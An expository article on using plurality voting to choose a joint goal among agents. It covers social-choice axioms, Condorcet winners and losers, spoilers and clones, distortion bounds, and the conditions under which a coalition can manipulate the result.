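# Choosing a joint goal by plurality vote, and whether a coalition can manipulate it

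## Agents, goals and the plurality rule

Under the plurality rule, each member of a group votes for one option, and the option with the most votes wins. The rule is also called "first past the post", and it is the most widely used voting method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*. The options are often candidates for office, but they can also be goals, meaning states of affairs a group could try to bring about. Several agents (people, organisations or computer programs with wants of their own) can use the rule to choose a goal when they disagree about what to pursue and can act on only one.

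The terms here come from social choice theory, the study of rules that turn many individual preferences into one collective decision. There is a set of agents and a set of possible goals. A *goal profile* records, for each agent, which goal it holds or how it ranks all the goals from best to worst. A rule takes the goal profile and returns one *joint goal*, on which the whole group then acts. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, gives the standard name for such a rule, a "social choice function", and distinguishes it from a "social welfare function", which returns a complete ranking for the group.

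The rule uses only what the agents report, so an agent that expects to dislike the result may do better by reporting something untrue. Several agents may also be able to improve the result for themselves by coordinating their reports, even when none of them could do so alone.

### What "joint goal" can mean

Researchers have used "joint goal" to mean at least three things: a goal that all the agents already share, a compromise among their goals, or one agent's goal that the group selects. Plurality voting produces the third kind.

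Teamwork research mostly deals with shared goals. Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, gave simulated helicopter pilots an explicit model of teamwork. Simpler programs had failed in odd ways. In one case, a company commander flew home alone and left the rest of the company at the battle position. The model centres on the "joint persistent goal". A team has one when its members mutually believe that the goal is still unachieved, mutually know that they all want it, and remain committed until they all know that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. A pilot who privately finds out that the goal has lapsed has to tell the others. To set up such a goal, one agent sends a request and the others confirm or refuse, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. Tambe left open what a team should do after a refusal, which is when a voting rule becomes useful. In the philosophy of joint action,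 Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, use collective goals to ask what separates acting jointly from acting side by side.

*The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2011) gives an example of a compromise. Three friends are planning a holiday and must decide whether it will be long or short, whether to include the seaside, and whether to include the mountains. Marie would accept a long holiday with both seaside and mountains, a short one in the mountains, or a short one at home. Alain would accept a long seaside holiday or a short mountain one. Pierre would accept a long seaside holiday or a short one at home. No plan suits all three. A merging operator, which combines goals written as logical formulas, can find the plans that come closest. For each plan, it counts how many of the three choices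 would have to change before each friend accepted it, then adds the friends' counts. Three plans have the lowest total, 1: a short holiday at home, a short one in the mountains, and a long one at the seaside. Each suits two of the friends and is one choice away from suiting the third. The group's goal is now "one of these three plans", which none of the friends had as a goal at the start.

Plurality cannot give a result like that, because the winner is always something that an agent named. If the friends voted on their three original goals, each goal would get one vote. Merging also differs from plurality in the conditions it is meant to satisfy. The logicians Konieczny and Pino Pérez set such conditions for merging beliefs, and Everaere and colleagues note that conditions of this kind serve for goals too. *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009) summarises two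 of them: merging must return the conjunction of what the agents hold whenever that is consistent, and when two agents disagree it must not prefer one of them. Merging therefore returns the shared goal if there is one. A plurality vote between two agents who disagree has to prefer one of them, and the outvoted agent acts on a goal it may not want.

One might avoid choosing between these meanings by inferring the joint goal from whatever the group does. Dastani and van der Torre (2002) gave an early formal account of this approach in *Wat is a Joint Goal?*. Each agent in their model has belief rules ("if x, expect y") and desire rules ("if x, want y"). An agent's own desires have an order of priority, but there is none between the desires of different agents. An agent compares decisions by the desires they leave unreached, meaning the rules whose condition x comes true while y does not. For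 any combination of decisions, one per agent, the positive joint goals are the wants that the combination fulfils, and the negative joint goals are the conditions that it keeps from arising. Dastani and van der Torre conclude that any group decision can be represented this way, so a group acts *as if* it were pursuing joint goals, whether its members cooperate or merely settle into an equilibrium where nobody can do better by changing course alone.

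In one of the paper's examples, the joint goal is a shared goal in the ordinary sense. Two agents both want p and q to be true. The first can bring about p and the second q, so they succeed only by cooperating. Another example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does best by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The only equilibrium is mutual defection. By the paper's definitions, the group's positive joint goal is that neither agent cooperates while the other defects, and mutual cooperation would also have met that goal. A notion of joint goal that fits even this case is very weak. It describes a decision already made, so agents who have not yet decided still need a procedure for deciding.

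### Scores, ties and a running example

Under plurality, each agent names one goal on its ballot. The *score* of a goal is the number of agents who name it, and the goal with the highest score becomes the joint goal. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) defines the rule to return every goal with the highest score, so it can return several. A group that has to act needs exactly one goal, so it also needs a *tie-breaking order*, a fixed order that decides between goals with equal scores.

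A *sincere ballot* reports the agent's true preferences. If the agent ranks the goals, its sincere ballot names the top one. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, class plurality as a "tops-only" rule because the agents' favourite goals alone determine the outcome.

Take nine agents who must choose among goals A, B and C, with ties going to the goal that comes first in the alphabet.

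| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

With sincere ballots, A scores 4, B scores 3 and C scores 2, so the joint goal is A. Five of the nine agents rank A last.

There is a sense in which A is nevertheless the nearest thing to agreement. Grossi presents plurality as a "closest consensus" rule: find the smallest number of ballots that would have to change before every agent had the same first choice, and take that choice. Unanimity on A requires five changed ballots, on B six and on C seven. So one could call the plurality winner a compromise after all, but only on a very crude measure of distance, where any change to a ranking costs the same as any other. Suppose instead that the cost of a change is the number of neighbouring goals that must swap places. To put B on top everywhere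 now takes one swap from each of the four A supporters and one from each of the two C supporters, six in all. Putting A on top takes two swaps from each of five agents, which is ten, and C would take eleven. On that measure the closest consensus is B. (This is the Borda rule, under which a goal earns more points the higher it stands in each ranking.)

### Gaining together

Suppose that one of the C supporters, who would rather have B than A, names B.

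| Ballots | A | B | C | Joint goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sincere | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
| One C supporter names B | 4 | 4 | 1 | A, on the tie-break |
| Both C supporters name B | 4 | 5 | 0 | B |

If one C supporter switches to B, A and B tie at 4 and the tie goes to A. If both C supporters switch, B wins by 5 to 4, which they both prefer to the sincere result. None of the nine agents could have gained by switching alone. The A supporters already have their favourite, and if a single B supporter moves to C, the scores for A, B and C are 4, 2 and 3, so A still wins.

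If the tie-breaking order had put B ahead of A, a single C supporter could have changed the result. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no single agent can gain by an insincere ballot in any profile. Plurality is not strategy-proof, even though every individual attempt fails in this profile. Grossi gives a three-agent counterexample with the same alphabetical tie-break. The rankings are A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, B, A. Each goal has one vote, so A wins on the tie-break. The third agent, who ranks A last, can name B instead and make B win by two votes to one.

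The two C supporters are a *coalition*, a set of agents who choose their ballots together. They have carried out a *coalitional manipulation* by changing their ballots to produce a joint goal that every member prefers to the sincere result. Definitions differ slightly. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, requires that every voter who changes a ballot prefers the new winner. Arribillaga and colleagues require that every member of the coalition gains, and they count as members agents who keep their truthful ballots as part of the joint plan. A profile open to manipulation under one definition is open to it under the other, since the members who changed nothing can always be left out. The size of the coalition can differ, though. In the example, the three B supporters also gain when B wins, so the coalition can be described as having two members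 or five.

The larger count is useful when the agents do not know one another's ballots. The C supporters' plan depends on how the other seven vote, because naming B would achieve nothing if B had no other support. Grossi points out that the usual definition of manipulation assumes full information about the other ballots, which is unrealistic in general but reasonable for small committees, where there are good opinion polls, or as a worst-case assumption. Arribillaga and colleagues ask what a coalition could recognise as profitable if it knew only its own members' preferences. Under plurality, the smallest coalition that ever has such an "obvious" manipulation contains half the agents, rounded up. With nine agents that is five, and the five who rank A last are such a coalition. A may win if they vote sincerely, but if they all name B, B wins however the other four vote.

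Grossi gives a historical example of such a coalition, a vote in the Roman senate in which Pliny demanded a decision by plurality among three options. In the stylised version, 102 senators rank the options A, B, C, another 101 rank them B, A, C, and the last 100 rank them C, B, A. A would have won if everyone had voted sincerely, but the last group, who ranked A lowest, voted for B, and B won. Two defectors would have been enough. In 1987 Lepelley and Mbih worked out exactly which profiles a coalition can manipulate under plurality, the first such characterisation according to *Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules* (2019).

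### Ranked preferences and all-or-nothing preferences

The C supporters had a reason to switch only because they preferred B to A. An agent may instead find each possible joint goal either acceptable or unacceptable, with no finer distinction. Such *all-or-nothing preferences* are called "dichotomous preferences" in the literature. In *Structure in Dichotomous Preferences*, Elkind and Lackner (2015) contrast total orders with dichotomous preferences, under which the voter approves some of the candidates and disapproves the rest.

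Whether a coalition can manipulate the vote depends on which kind of agent is voting. If the nine sincere ballots stay the same but each agent accepts only the goal it names, the C supporters can still make B win, but they no longer have a reason to, because A and B are equally unacceptable to them. No other coalition can make all its members better off either. A member gains only if the goal it accepts replaces A, so all the members would have to accept the same goal, B or C. They already name that goal, so changing their ballots cannot add to its score.

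This answer depends on the requirement that every member gain. Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues (2024) distinguish two standards in *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting*. A rule is weakly group-strategyproof if no coalition can make all its members strictly better off, and strongly group-strategyproof if no coalition can make even one member better off without making another worse off. The two standards are equivalent for strict rankings and a single winner, because an agent is never indifferent between two goals, but all-or-nothing agents often are indifferent. In the nine-agent vote, the two C supporters could help the B supporters by naming B and lose nothing themselves, so the vote meets the weak standard but not the strong one.

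The kind of preference also determines which theorems apply. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more options, any strategy-proof rule that always picks a single winner and lets each option win under some set of votes must be a dictatorship, meaning it always chooses the same agent's favourite. The theorem assumes that agents rank the options strictly, and Caragiannis and colleagues point out that it does not apply where agents only approve or disapprove of each option.

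An all-or-nothing agent may accept more than one goal, which creates a different problem under plurality. If the five agents who rank A last accept both B and C, each can truthfully vote for either. If three vote for B and two for C, A wins with four votes and all five are dissatisfied. They can get an acceptable goal without lying if they all agree to vote for B. Under the approval rule, where each agent marks every goal it accepts, they need no such agreement, because B and C get five marks each, A gets four, and the alphabetical tie-break picks B. Brams and Fishburn, in *Approval Voting*, proved that approval voting is the most strategy-proof of the single-ballot systems that do not use rankings. Vorsatz, in *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences*, showed that for all-or-nothing agents it is the only strategy-proof rule that also treats all agents alike, treats all options alike and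 responds strictly to added support.

It can be hard to tell which kind of agent one is dealing with. Everaere and colleagues model a goal as a division of outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and they describe this division as an approximation of the agent's full preferences. If the two C supporters in the nine-agent vote prefer B to A, a model that records only their acceptance of C will wrongly class the vote as safe from coalitions, because the two of them can overturn the result together.

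## Social-choice properties that plurality has and lacks

Social choice theorists compare voting rules by their properties, which they also call axioms. A rule has a property only if the property holds for every possible goal profile, so one counterexample shows that the rule lacks it. Plurality has several of the basic properties, and the proofs take a line or two because only the scores affect the result. The properties it lacks mostly concern second and lower choices, which a plurality ballot does not record.

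### Properties that plurality has

A rule has *anonymity* if its outcome does not depend on which agent casts which ballot. Plurality has this property because when two agents exchange ballots, every score stays the same, and so does the winner.

*Neutrality* is equal treatment of the goals. If every agent who named A now names B, and every agent who named B now names A, the two goals should swap places in the result. Their scores swap, so plurality is neutral as long as it can return a tie. A tie-breaking order violates neutrality, but a group that needs a single winner must favour a goal, favour an agent or draw lots. For example, suppose there are two agents, and one names A while the other names B. Swapping their ballots has the same effect as swapping the goals. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same, while neutrality requires A and B to swap places in it, so neither can win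 alone.

*Monotonicity* means that a winning goal still wins if it gains support. Plurality has this property because if A is winning and an agent switches from B to A, A's score rises and no other score does. Instant-runoff voting lacks it. That rule repeatedly eliminates the goal with the fewest first choices, so extra support for the leader can change which rival is eliminated first and make the leader lose.

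Under *reinforcement*, two separate groups that choose the same goal still choose it after they merge. Plurality has this property because the groups' scores add up, so a goal with the highest score in each group has the highest total.

*Participation* means that an agent never gets a worse result by voting sincerely than by abstaining. Plurality has this property because an extra sincere ballot raises only the score of the agent's favourite, so either the result stays the same or the favourite wins. In the nine-agent vote, the two C supporters would gain nothing by abstaining, since A would still beat B by 4 to 3.

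A rule is *Pareto efficient* if it never chooses a goal Y when there is another goal X that every agent prefers to Y. Plurality has this property when ballots are sincere, because nobody names Y. But if the agents all wrongly believe that X has no chance, and name Y to keep out a third goal, Y wins even though everyone prefers X.

### Condorcet winners and losers

A *Condorcet winner* is a goal that beats every other goal in a head-to-head majority vote, and a *Condorcet loser* is one that loses to every other goal. In the nine-agent profile, B beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 7 to 2, so B is the Condorcet winner. C also beats A by 5 to 4, so plurality chooses the Condorcet loser, A.

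The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda published an example of the same kind in 1784, and *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (Doi and Nakamura, 2026) reproduces it. Eight of 21 voters rank the candidates A > B > C, seven rank them B > C > A, and six rank them C > B > A. A wins with eight votes, although the other 13 voters prefer both B and C to A. Borda compared B and C to athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third who is weaker than both.

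Borda's remedy was the Borda rule, which here gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. B then wins with 28 points, against 19 for C and 16 for A. Both Borda's rule and plurality are *scoring rules*, which award points by position; plurality awards one point for first place only. Fishburn and Gehrlein stated in 1976 that Borda's is the only scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser. On average, a rule partway between the two, with a little credit for second place, elects the Condorcet loser less often than plurality does. But Doi and Nakamura prove that every scoring rule other than Borda's and plurality itself elects the Condorcet loser in some profile where plurality does not, so Borda's is the only replacement that never does worse than plurality in this respect.

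Plurality can fail to choose a Condorcet winner, partly because of other properties it has. Any rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one violates reinforcement. Suppose six agents divide equally among the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so there is no Condorcet winner, and a rule that treats all agents equally and all goals equally must return a three-way tie. In a second group, two agents rank the goals B, A, C and one ranks them A, B, C, so B is the Condorcet winner. B is the only goal that both groups choose, so reinforcement requires the merged group to choose B. But in the merged group A beats both B and C by 5 to 4, so the rule must choose A. With four or more goals, single-winner rules that always elect the Condorcet winner also fail participation once the group is large enough.

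### Power over the list of goals

A beat B in the nine-agent vote only because C was available. The table shows the results when someone changes the list of options and the same nine agents still vote sincerely.

| Goals on the list | Scores | Joint goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 4, 3, 2 | A |
| A, B | 4, 5 | B |
| A1, A2, B, C; A's supporters divide equally | 2, 2, 3, 2 | B |
| A1, A2, B, C; A's supporters all prefer A1 | 4, 0, 3, 2 | A1 |

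In the first row C is a *spoiler*, a losing option whose presence prevents another loser from winning. In the third row two versions of A split A's support. They might be "finish the bridge by May" and "finish the bridge by June". These versions are *clones*, which are options that every voter ranks next to each other. Tideman proposed a condition called *independence of clones* in 1987, and *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) states it for pairs. Removing one of two clones should not change the winner, except that if the removed clone had won, the remaining one may win in its place. Few rules for ranked ballots meet this condition. Instant-runoff voting does, and so do two rules based on head-to-head majorities, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule.

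The last row of the table shows that a clone need not do any damage under plurality. If everyone agrees that A2 is slightly worse than A1, A2 gets no votes. Goto (2026), in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, shows that a clone never does damage under plurality in this case. A clone can do damage when agents disagree about which version is better, but not every split changes the winner. If A's supporters split 3 to 1, A1 still wins, because it ties with B at three votes and the tie-break favors it.

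Borda's rule has the opposite weakness to plurality, in that a goal's supporters, rather than its opponents, may want to propose extra versions of it. In Goto's example, two voters prefer x to y and three prefer y to x, so y wins. If an inferior copy of x, called x′, is added and all five voters rank it immediately below x, the scores become 7 for x and 6 for y, so x wins.

Whoever draws up the list can therefore change the joint goal without altering any ballots. Someone who wants B can remove C, or add a second version of A that is attractive enough to split A's supporters. This is usually called *strategic nomination*. Candidates may also do it themselves, and *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) models candidates who each decide whether to run or drop out. Where agents propose the goals, C's supporters could get B by withdrawing C and voting sincerely for the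 best remaining goal. This changes the joint goal from A to B, but it is not coalitional manipulation as defined earlier, because nobody misreports anything. A group that worries about insincere ballots has as much reason to worry about who can add and remove goals.

A clone-proof rule helps less than one might expect, because real options are seldom exact clones. Delemazure proves that with four or more options, none of the three rules keeps even a weak form of the guarantee for near-clones, however close to exact they are. Delemazure also examined Scottish local elections, votes in small deliberating juries and judges' rankings in figure skating. In these data, however, the closer two options were to being perfect clones, the less often removing one changed the result, especially under the clone-proof rules.

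### May's theorem and the defence of plurality

With only two goals, there are no spoilers and no vote splitting. In a theorem published in 1952, Kenneth May showed that simple majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions. The rule must accept every possible combination of votes, and it must be anonymous, neutral and *positively responsive*. The last condition means that if an option is winning or tied, and one or more voters switch to it while nobody else changes their vote, it is then the sole winner.

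In 2006 Goodin and List, in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, extended this to any number of options. If each voter names one option or abstains, plurality is the only rule that meets May's four conditions. (In their version the rule may return a tie.)

The scores from the nine-agent vote illustrate the proof. By anonymity, only the scores can matter. If a rule chose B when A, B and C score 4, 3 and 2, neutrality would require it to choose A when the scores are 3, 4 and 2, because the names of A and B have simply been exchanged. But moving one vote from A to B also changes the scores from 4, 3 and 2 to 3, 4 and 2. B was already winning and has gained a vote, so positive responsiveness would require B to be the sole winner, and the rule cannot satisfy both requirements. The same argument excludes any rule that lets a goal win with fewer votes than another. Only the goals with the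 highest score can therefore win, and neutrality requires all of them to tie.

This defence applies only when each ballot names a single candidate. Goodin and List accept the philosopher Michael Dummett's complaint that the number of voters who think a candidate the worst matters as much as the number who think it the best. But they argue that no counting method can use information the ballots do not contain, so such complaints are really about ballots with room for only one name. They add that these ballots hide the paradoxes of majority voting without solving them.

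The argument is stronger for a group that would find it hard to change its ballot. Goodin and List have national elections in mind, where a new ballot means new rules for millions of voters. A committee of nine could adopt ranked ballots in a few minutes, and nothing in the theorem counts against doing so. Goodin and List also show that with approval ballots, almost the same conditions single out the approval rule instead of plurality. Only anonymity has to be stronger, so that nobody can tell which marks came from the same voter, as if each option had its own ballot box. Otherwise a rule could, for example, give half weight to the marks of a voter who approved two options.

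Ching (1996), in *A simple characterization of plurality rule*, shows that when the lists of voters and candidates can vary, plurality is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and *independence of dominated candidates*. The last condition requires that removing a candidate whom everyone ranks below the same rival does not change the result. Goto reaches the same conclusion from a weaker version of this condition, which applies only to a clone that everyone ranks immediately below the original.

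Ching's result lets voters rank every alternative, but its axioms force the rule to count only first choices. The first step uses Young's 1975 theorem that anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement leave only scoring rules, some of which use a second set of points to break ties. If one voter prefers x to y and another prefers y to x, the two alternatives tie. Adding x′ immediately below x on both ballots turns them into x, x′, y and y, x, x′. If first, second and third places are worth a, b and c points, x has a + b and y has a + c. Because x′ is dominated, adding it must leave x and y tied, so b equals c. Second place is therefore worth no more than third, which leaves plurality as the only sensible rule.

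Together, the four axioms rule out giving a candidate any credit for being widely acceptable as a second choice, though each looks harmless alone. An agent who thinks B should win the nine-agent vote must reject at least one of them. Independence of dominated candidates is probably the easiest to give up, since a candidate's position relative to a dominated rival might roughly indicate how strongly voters favour it. The obvious objection is that using such information let an inferior copy of x change the winner in Goto's example.

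### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, concerns rules that return a complete ranking for the group. With three or more options, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts every possible profile of rankings.
- If every agent ranks X above Y, the group ranks X above Y (the Pareto condition).
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each agent ranks X against Y (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
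- No agent is a dictator whose ranking always becomes the group's.

Plurality becomes a rule of this kind if the group ranks the goals by score. It accepts every profile and has no dictator, but it fails the other two conditions, as Goodin and List note.

The C supporters' manipulation of the nine-agent vote shows the failure of independence. When they move B from second place to first, no ballot changes its order of A and B, yet the group's order of the two is reversed. Their opportunity arises because the contest between A and B depends on where C stands. (Arrow's condition holds the list of goals fixed and lets the rankings change, so it is distinct from the question of what happens when somebody strikes C from the list.)

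The Pareto failure is milder. If all nine agents rank the goals A, B, C, the scores are 9, 0 and 0, so the group ranking ties B and C although every agent prefers B to C. This does not matter to a group that needs only a winner, because the winner is still efficient. The failure of independence is not unique to plurality, since by Arrow's theorem every non-dictatorial rule that accepts all profiles and satisfies Pareto also fails it. How rules fail and how much harm results matter more when choosing between them.

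### How much the group can lose

One way to measure the harm is to give each agent a numerical utility for each goal and compare totals. The *distortion* of a rule, which Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced in 2006, is the largest possible ratio between the total utility of the best goal for the group and that of the goal the rule chose. *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010) shows that plurality's distortion is at most m², where m is the number of goals.

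If no utility is negative, each agent's utilities sum to one, and all agents vote sincerely, then the highest total utility of any goal is at most m² times the winner's total, where m is the number of goals. With n agents, there are n votes for m goals, so the winner has at least n/m of them. Each agent who voted for the winner likes it at least as much as any other goal, so that agent's utility for it is at least the average, 1/m. The winner's total is therefore at least n/m × 1/m = n/m². No goal can have a total above n, because no agent gives it more than 1. The ratio of the highest total to the winner's total therefore cannot exceed n divided by n/m², which is m².

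For three goals the bound is 9. The loss under the nine-agent ballots can't be that large, but it can still be considerable. If A's supporters value all three goals almost equally, A's total is about 4/3. B's total could then be as high as 16/3: 4/3 from A's supporters, 3 from its own supporters, and 1 from C's supporters if they divide their utility equally between C and B. Choosing A would then give the group about a quarter of the utility it would get from B. The same ballots are consistent with every agent caring only about its favourite, in which case A is the best choice, with a total of 4.

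The bound depends on the assumption that each agent's utilities sum to one. This gives every agent the same total utility to distribute, so an agent who cares strongly about the outcome counts no more than one who barely cares. Without this assumption there is no bound, because a single outvoted agent could place an arbitrarily high value on its goal.

With 100 goals, a bound of m² allows a loss by a factor of 10,000, but no deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a bound of a better order. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues sketch the reason in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*. Suppose m − 2 of the goals share the first places equally, and each of the other two, X and Y, is the second choice of half of the agents. If the rule picks a goal with first places, its n/(m − 2) supporters may be indifferent among all the goals while everyone else gives it no value,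 so its total is n/(m(m − 2)). The agents who rank X second may value it as much as their favourite, which gives X a total of about n/4 and makes the ratio roughly m²/4. If the rule picks X or Y instead, that goal may be worthless to everybody.

Borda's rule can choose a goal that benefits no agent. Suppose three agents rank four goals A, B, C, D; C, B, D, A; and D, B, A, C. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, B wins with 6 points against 4 for each of the others. B is also the Condorcet winner. Yet if each agent cares only about its favourite, B benefits none of them. Plurality cannot choose such a goal, because its winner is always some agent's favourite.

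This result favors plurality, but it assumes that rankings reflect utilities exactly. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) let agents make mistakes. Utilities in their model lie between 0 and 1, and the more an agent prefers one goal to another, the more likely it is to rank that goal higher. A parameter β sets how reliable the rankings are. At β = 5, an agent ranks a goal worth 1 above a goal worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. In a very large group, Borda's rule then has a distortion of at most about 5.1, however many goals there are. Plurality's distortion grows with the number of goals, again because of vote splitting, and is at least about 49 for 100 goals. Even a little noise stops a goal that is useless to everyone from looking like a strong second choice, which removes Borda's worst case but not plurality's.

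Caragiannis and Procaccia's method keeps the plurality count and avoids most of the loss. Each agent names a goal at random, with a probability equal to its utility for that goal. A goal's expected score is then its total utility, and in a large group the actual scores are close to the expected ones. The distortion is constant once the number of agents is of the order of m ln m, and it approaches 1, meaning no loss, when there are at least m² agents. They intended the method for fully cooperative agents that follow instructions. An agent with its own interests has no reason to name a goal it likes less when the draw selects one.

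### What plurality asks of the agents

Plurality's strongest practical advantage is how little information it needs. Caragiannis and Procaccia give the example of rovers on Mars that have weak transmitters and must often choose a joint plan. If there are a million possible plans, a rover has to send about 20 million bits to rate each one on a scale from one to a million, but only 20 bits to name one plan. Each agent also has less to work out, since it needs to identify only its favourite. Separate groups can tally their own ballots and add the totals, and anyone who can see the ballots can easily check the count.

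Goodin and List mention another practical advantage of plurality, which is that it may concentrate votes on a few leading candidates. In California's 2003 recall election, five of the 135 candidates received 98% of the votes. If some of those voters abandoned a favourite who had no chance, the advantage comes from insincere voting, and the properties that depend on sincere ballots no longer hold.

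Despite these advantages, none of the 22 voting experts polled in 2010 approved of plurality, according to *Conquering the Multiverse* (2025). They were considering public elections, where a difference of twenty bits hardly matters.

### How often the failures occur

A voting rule fails an axiom if it violates it in even one profile, which does not tell us whether a group will ever encounter such a profile. Estimating how often this happens requires either a model of how preferences arise or a collection of real votes. Doi and Nakamura report calculations that Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes made in 2000 for three candidates and 101 voters. When there is a Condorcet loser, plurality elects it with a probability of 4.7%. Giving a tenth of a point for second place lowers the probability to 2.4%, and giving three tenths lowers it to 0.5%. These intermediate rules therefore elect Condorcet losers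 much less often than plurality, even though they do not improve on it in every profile. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) also reports that plurality elects Condorcet losers much more often than any commonly studied ranked rule.

Such probabilities depend heavily on the model. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) notes that one standard model, in which every possible division of the voters among the rankings is equally likely, typically gives much higher spoiler rates than occur in real elections.

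How often a Condorcet winner exists also depends on the setting. *BallotRank* (2026) reports one in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only 74% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. Small groups choosing what to do probably resemble the online polls more than the council elections. If so, perhaps a quarter of their votes have no Condorcet winner that plurality could fail to elect.

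## When a coalition can change the joint goal

In the nine-agent vote, A won with four votes, although five agents preferred B to A. In any plurality vote, comparing the winner's vote count with the number of agents who prefer a particular rival to the winner shows whether a coalition can make that rival win instead.

### The test

Let w be the goal that wins when every agent votes sincerely, and let c be another goal. A coalition can make c win if and only if the agents who prefer c to w outnumber the agents who voted for w. If the tie-breaking order puts c ahead of w, equal numbers are enough.

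Every member of the coalition must prefer c to w. An agent whose sincere ballot named w likes w best, so it cannot be a member, and w keeps its full score whatever the coalition does. Votes for c can come only from members and from outsiders who named c sincerely, all of whom prefer c to w. If there are too few of these agents to overtake w, no coalition can make c win.

If there are enough, they can all name c, which puts c ahead of w. A third goal d had no more votes than w to begin with and can only have lost some, so c is ahead of d as well. (If all three tie, the tie-breaking order must put w ahead of d, since w won the sincere vote. It also puts c ahead of w, so c wins.)

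Durand (2025) makes the same comparison in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*. Lepelley and Mbih require c to finish ahead of every other goal, with a separate inequality for each. *Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules* derives the same inequalities from a general method. The argument about d shows that only the inequality for w matters, so these conditions are no more demanding than the single comparison.

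A coalition can coordinate easily under plurality because all its members can cast the same ballot. Durand calls this "unison" manipulation and gives an example of a rule where it fails. The rule awards seven points for first place, six for second and none for third. Three voters rank the candidates A, C, B and five rank them B, A, C, so A wins with 51 points to B's 35. For B to win, its five supporters must keep A and C below 35 points each, yet every ballot has to give six points to one or the other. A already has 21 points from the other three voters and C has 18, so each has room for only two more sixes, which covers four of the five ballots. Under a two-round system, the members may have to split their votes. If they want c to win but w would beat c head to head, they must keep w out of the second round by lifting both c and a third candidate above w.

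With the test in hand, one can see that a plurality winner is vulnerable whenever a majority prefers some other goal to it. The agents who named w all belong to the minority in that comparison, so the majority outnumbers them. A majority is not necessary, though. Take 100 agents:

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | A | C |
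| 15 | C | A | B |
| 10 | C | B | A |

A wins with 40 votes and is also the Condorcet winner, beating B by 55 to 45 and C by 75 to 25. But the 45 agents who prefer B to A outnumber A's 40 voters, so they can make B win by voting together. Six of the last ten agents switching to B is enough, since B then wins by 41 to 40. In the nine-agent vote, the C supporters' manipulation replaced the Condorcet loser with the Condorcet winner, but here the same manoeuvre removes a Condorcet winner. Strategic voting is therefore not a general remedy for plurality's failures.

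### How many agents must switch

Each agent who switches to c adds one vote to it and takes none from w. The number of switches needed is therefore w's lead plus one, or just the lead if the tie-breaking order favours c. The agents available to switch are those who prefer c to w but named something else. The nine-agent vote offers two possibilities:

| Goal to install | Agents who prefer it to A | Score of A | Switches needed | Agents available |
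| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 (the C supporters) |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 (the B supporters) |

So B's supporters could also have replaced A with C by naming C. Each plan works only if every agent in the group follows it. If both groups carry out their plans, the scores for A, B and C become 4, 2 and 3, and A remains the joint goal.

For other scoring rules, finding the smallest coalition is harder. In *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, Pritchard and Wilson write it as an optimisation problem, specifically an integer linear program, whose unknowns are how many voters with each ranking to recruit and what those voters should report. They prove that for large electorates with randomly drawn rankings, it is enough to consider coalitions that make the runner-up win. This makes sense because the runner-up trails the winner by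 the fewest points, and every alternative has plenty of voters a coalition could recruit.

In a small group, too few agents may be willing to join a coalition. Suppose the two C supporters in the nine-agent vote rank the goals C, A, B. Only three agents now prefer B to A, so no coalition can make B win, although it came second. Five agents still prefer C to A. The smallest successful coalition is the three B supporters, who can make C win by voting for it, even though it came last in the original vote.

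### All-or-nothing preferences

These coalitions depend on agents who care which of their less favoured goals wins. If preferences are all-or-nothing, no coalition can manipulate the approval rule so that all its members gain. Li, Plaxton and Sinha (2021) prove this in *The Obnoxious Facility Location Game with Dichotomous Preferences*, as a step towards a result about where to build things that some neighbours dislike, such as a school or a stadium.

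Suppose the goal w wins when all agents mark exactly the goals they accept, and a coalition changes its ballots so that c wins instead. If every member is better off, every member must find w unacceptable and c acceptable, so their truthful ballots all marked c and not w. Changing those ballots cannot add marks to c or take marks away from w. Since w was already ahead of c, or tied with it and favoured by the tie-breaking order, w still beats c, so c cannot have won. Li and colleagues show that the argument also holds when some voters' marks count for more than others', provided that the weights are fixed and public.

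The result also holds for plurality if each agent accepts exactly one goal. A truthful approval ballot then marks only that goal, so approval and plurality count truthful ballots in the same way, and agents have fewer ways to misreport under plurality.

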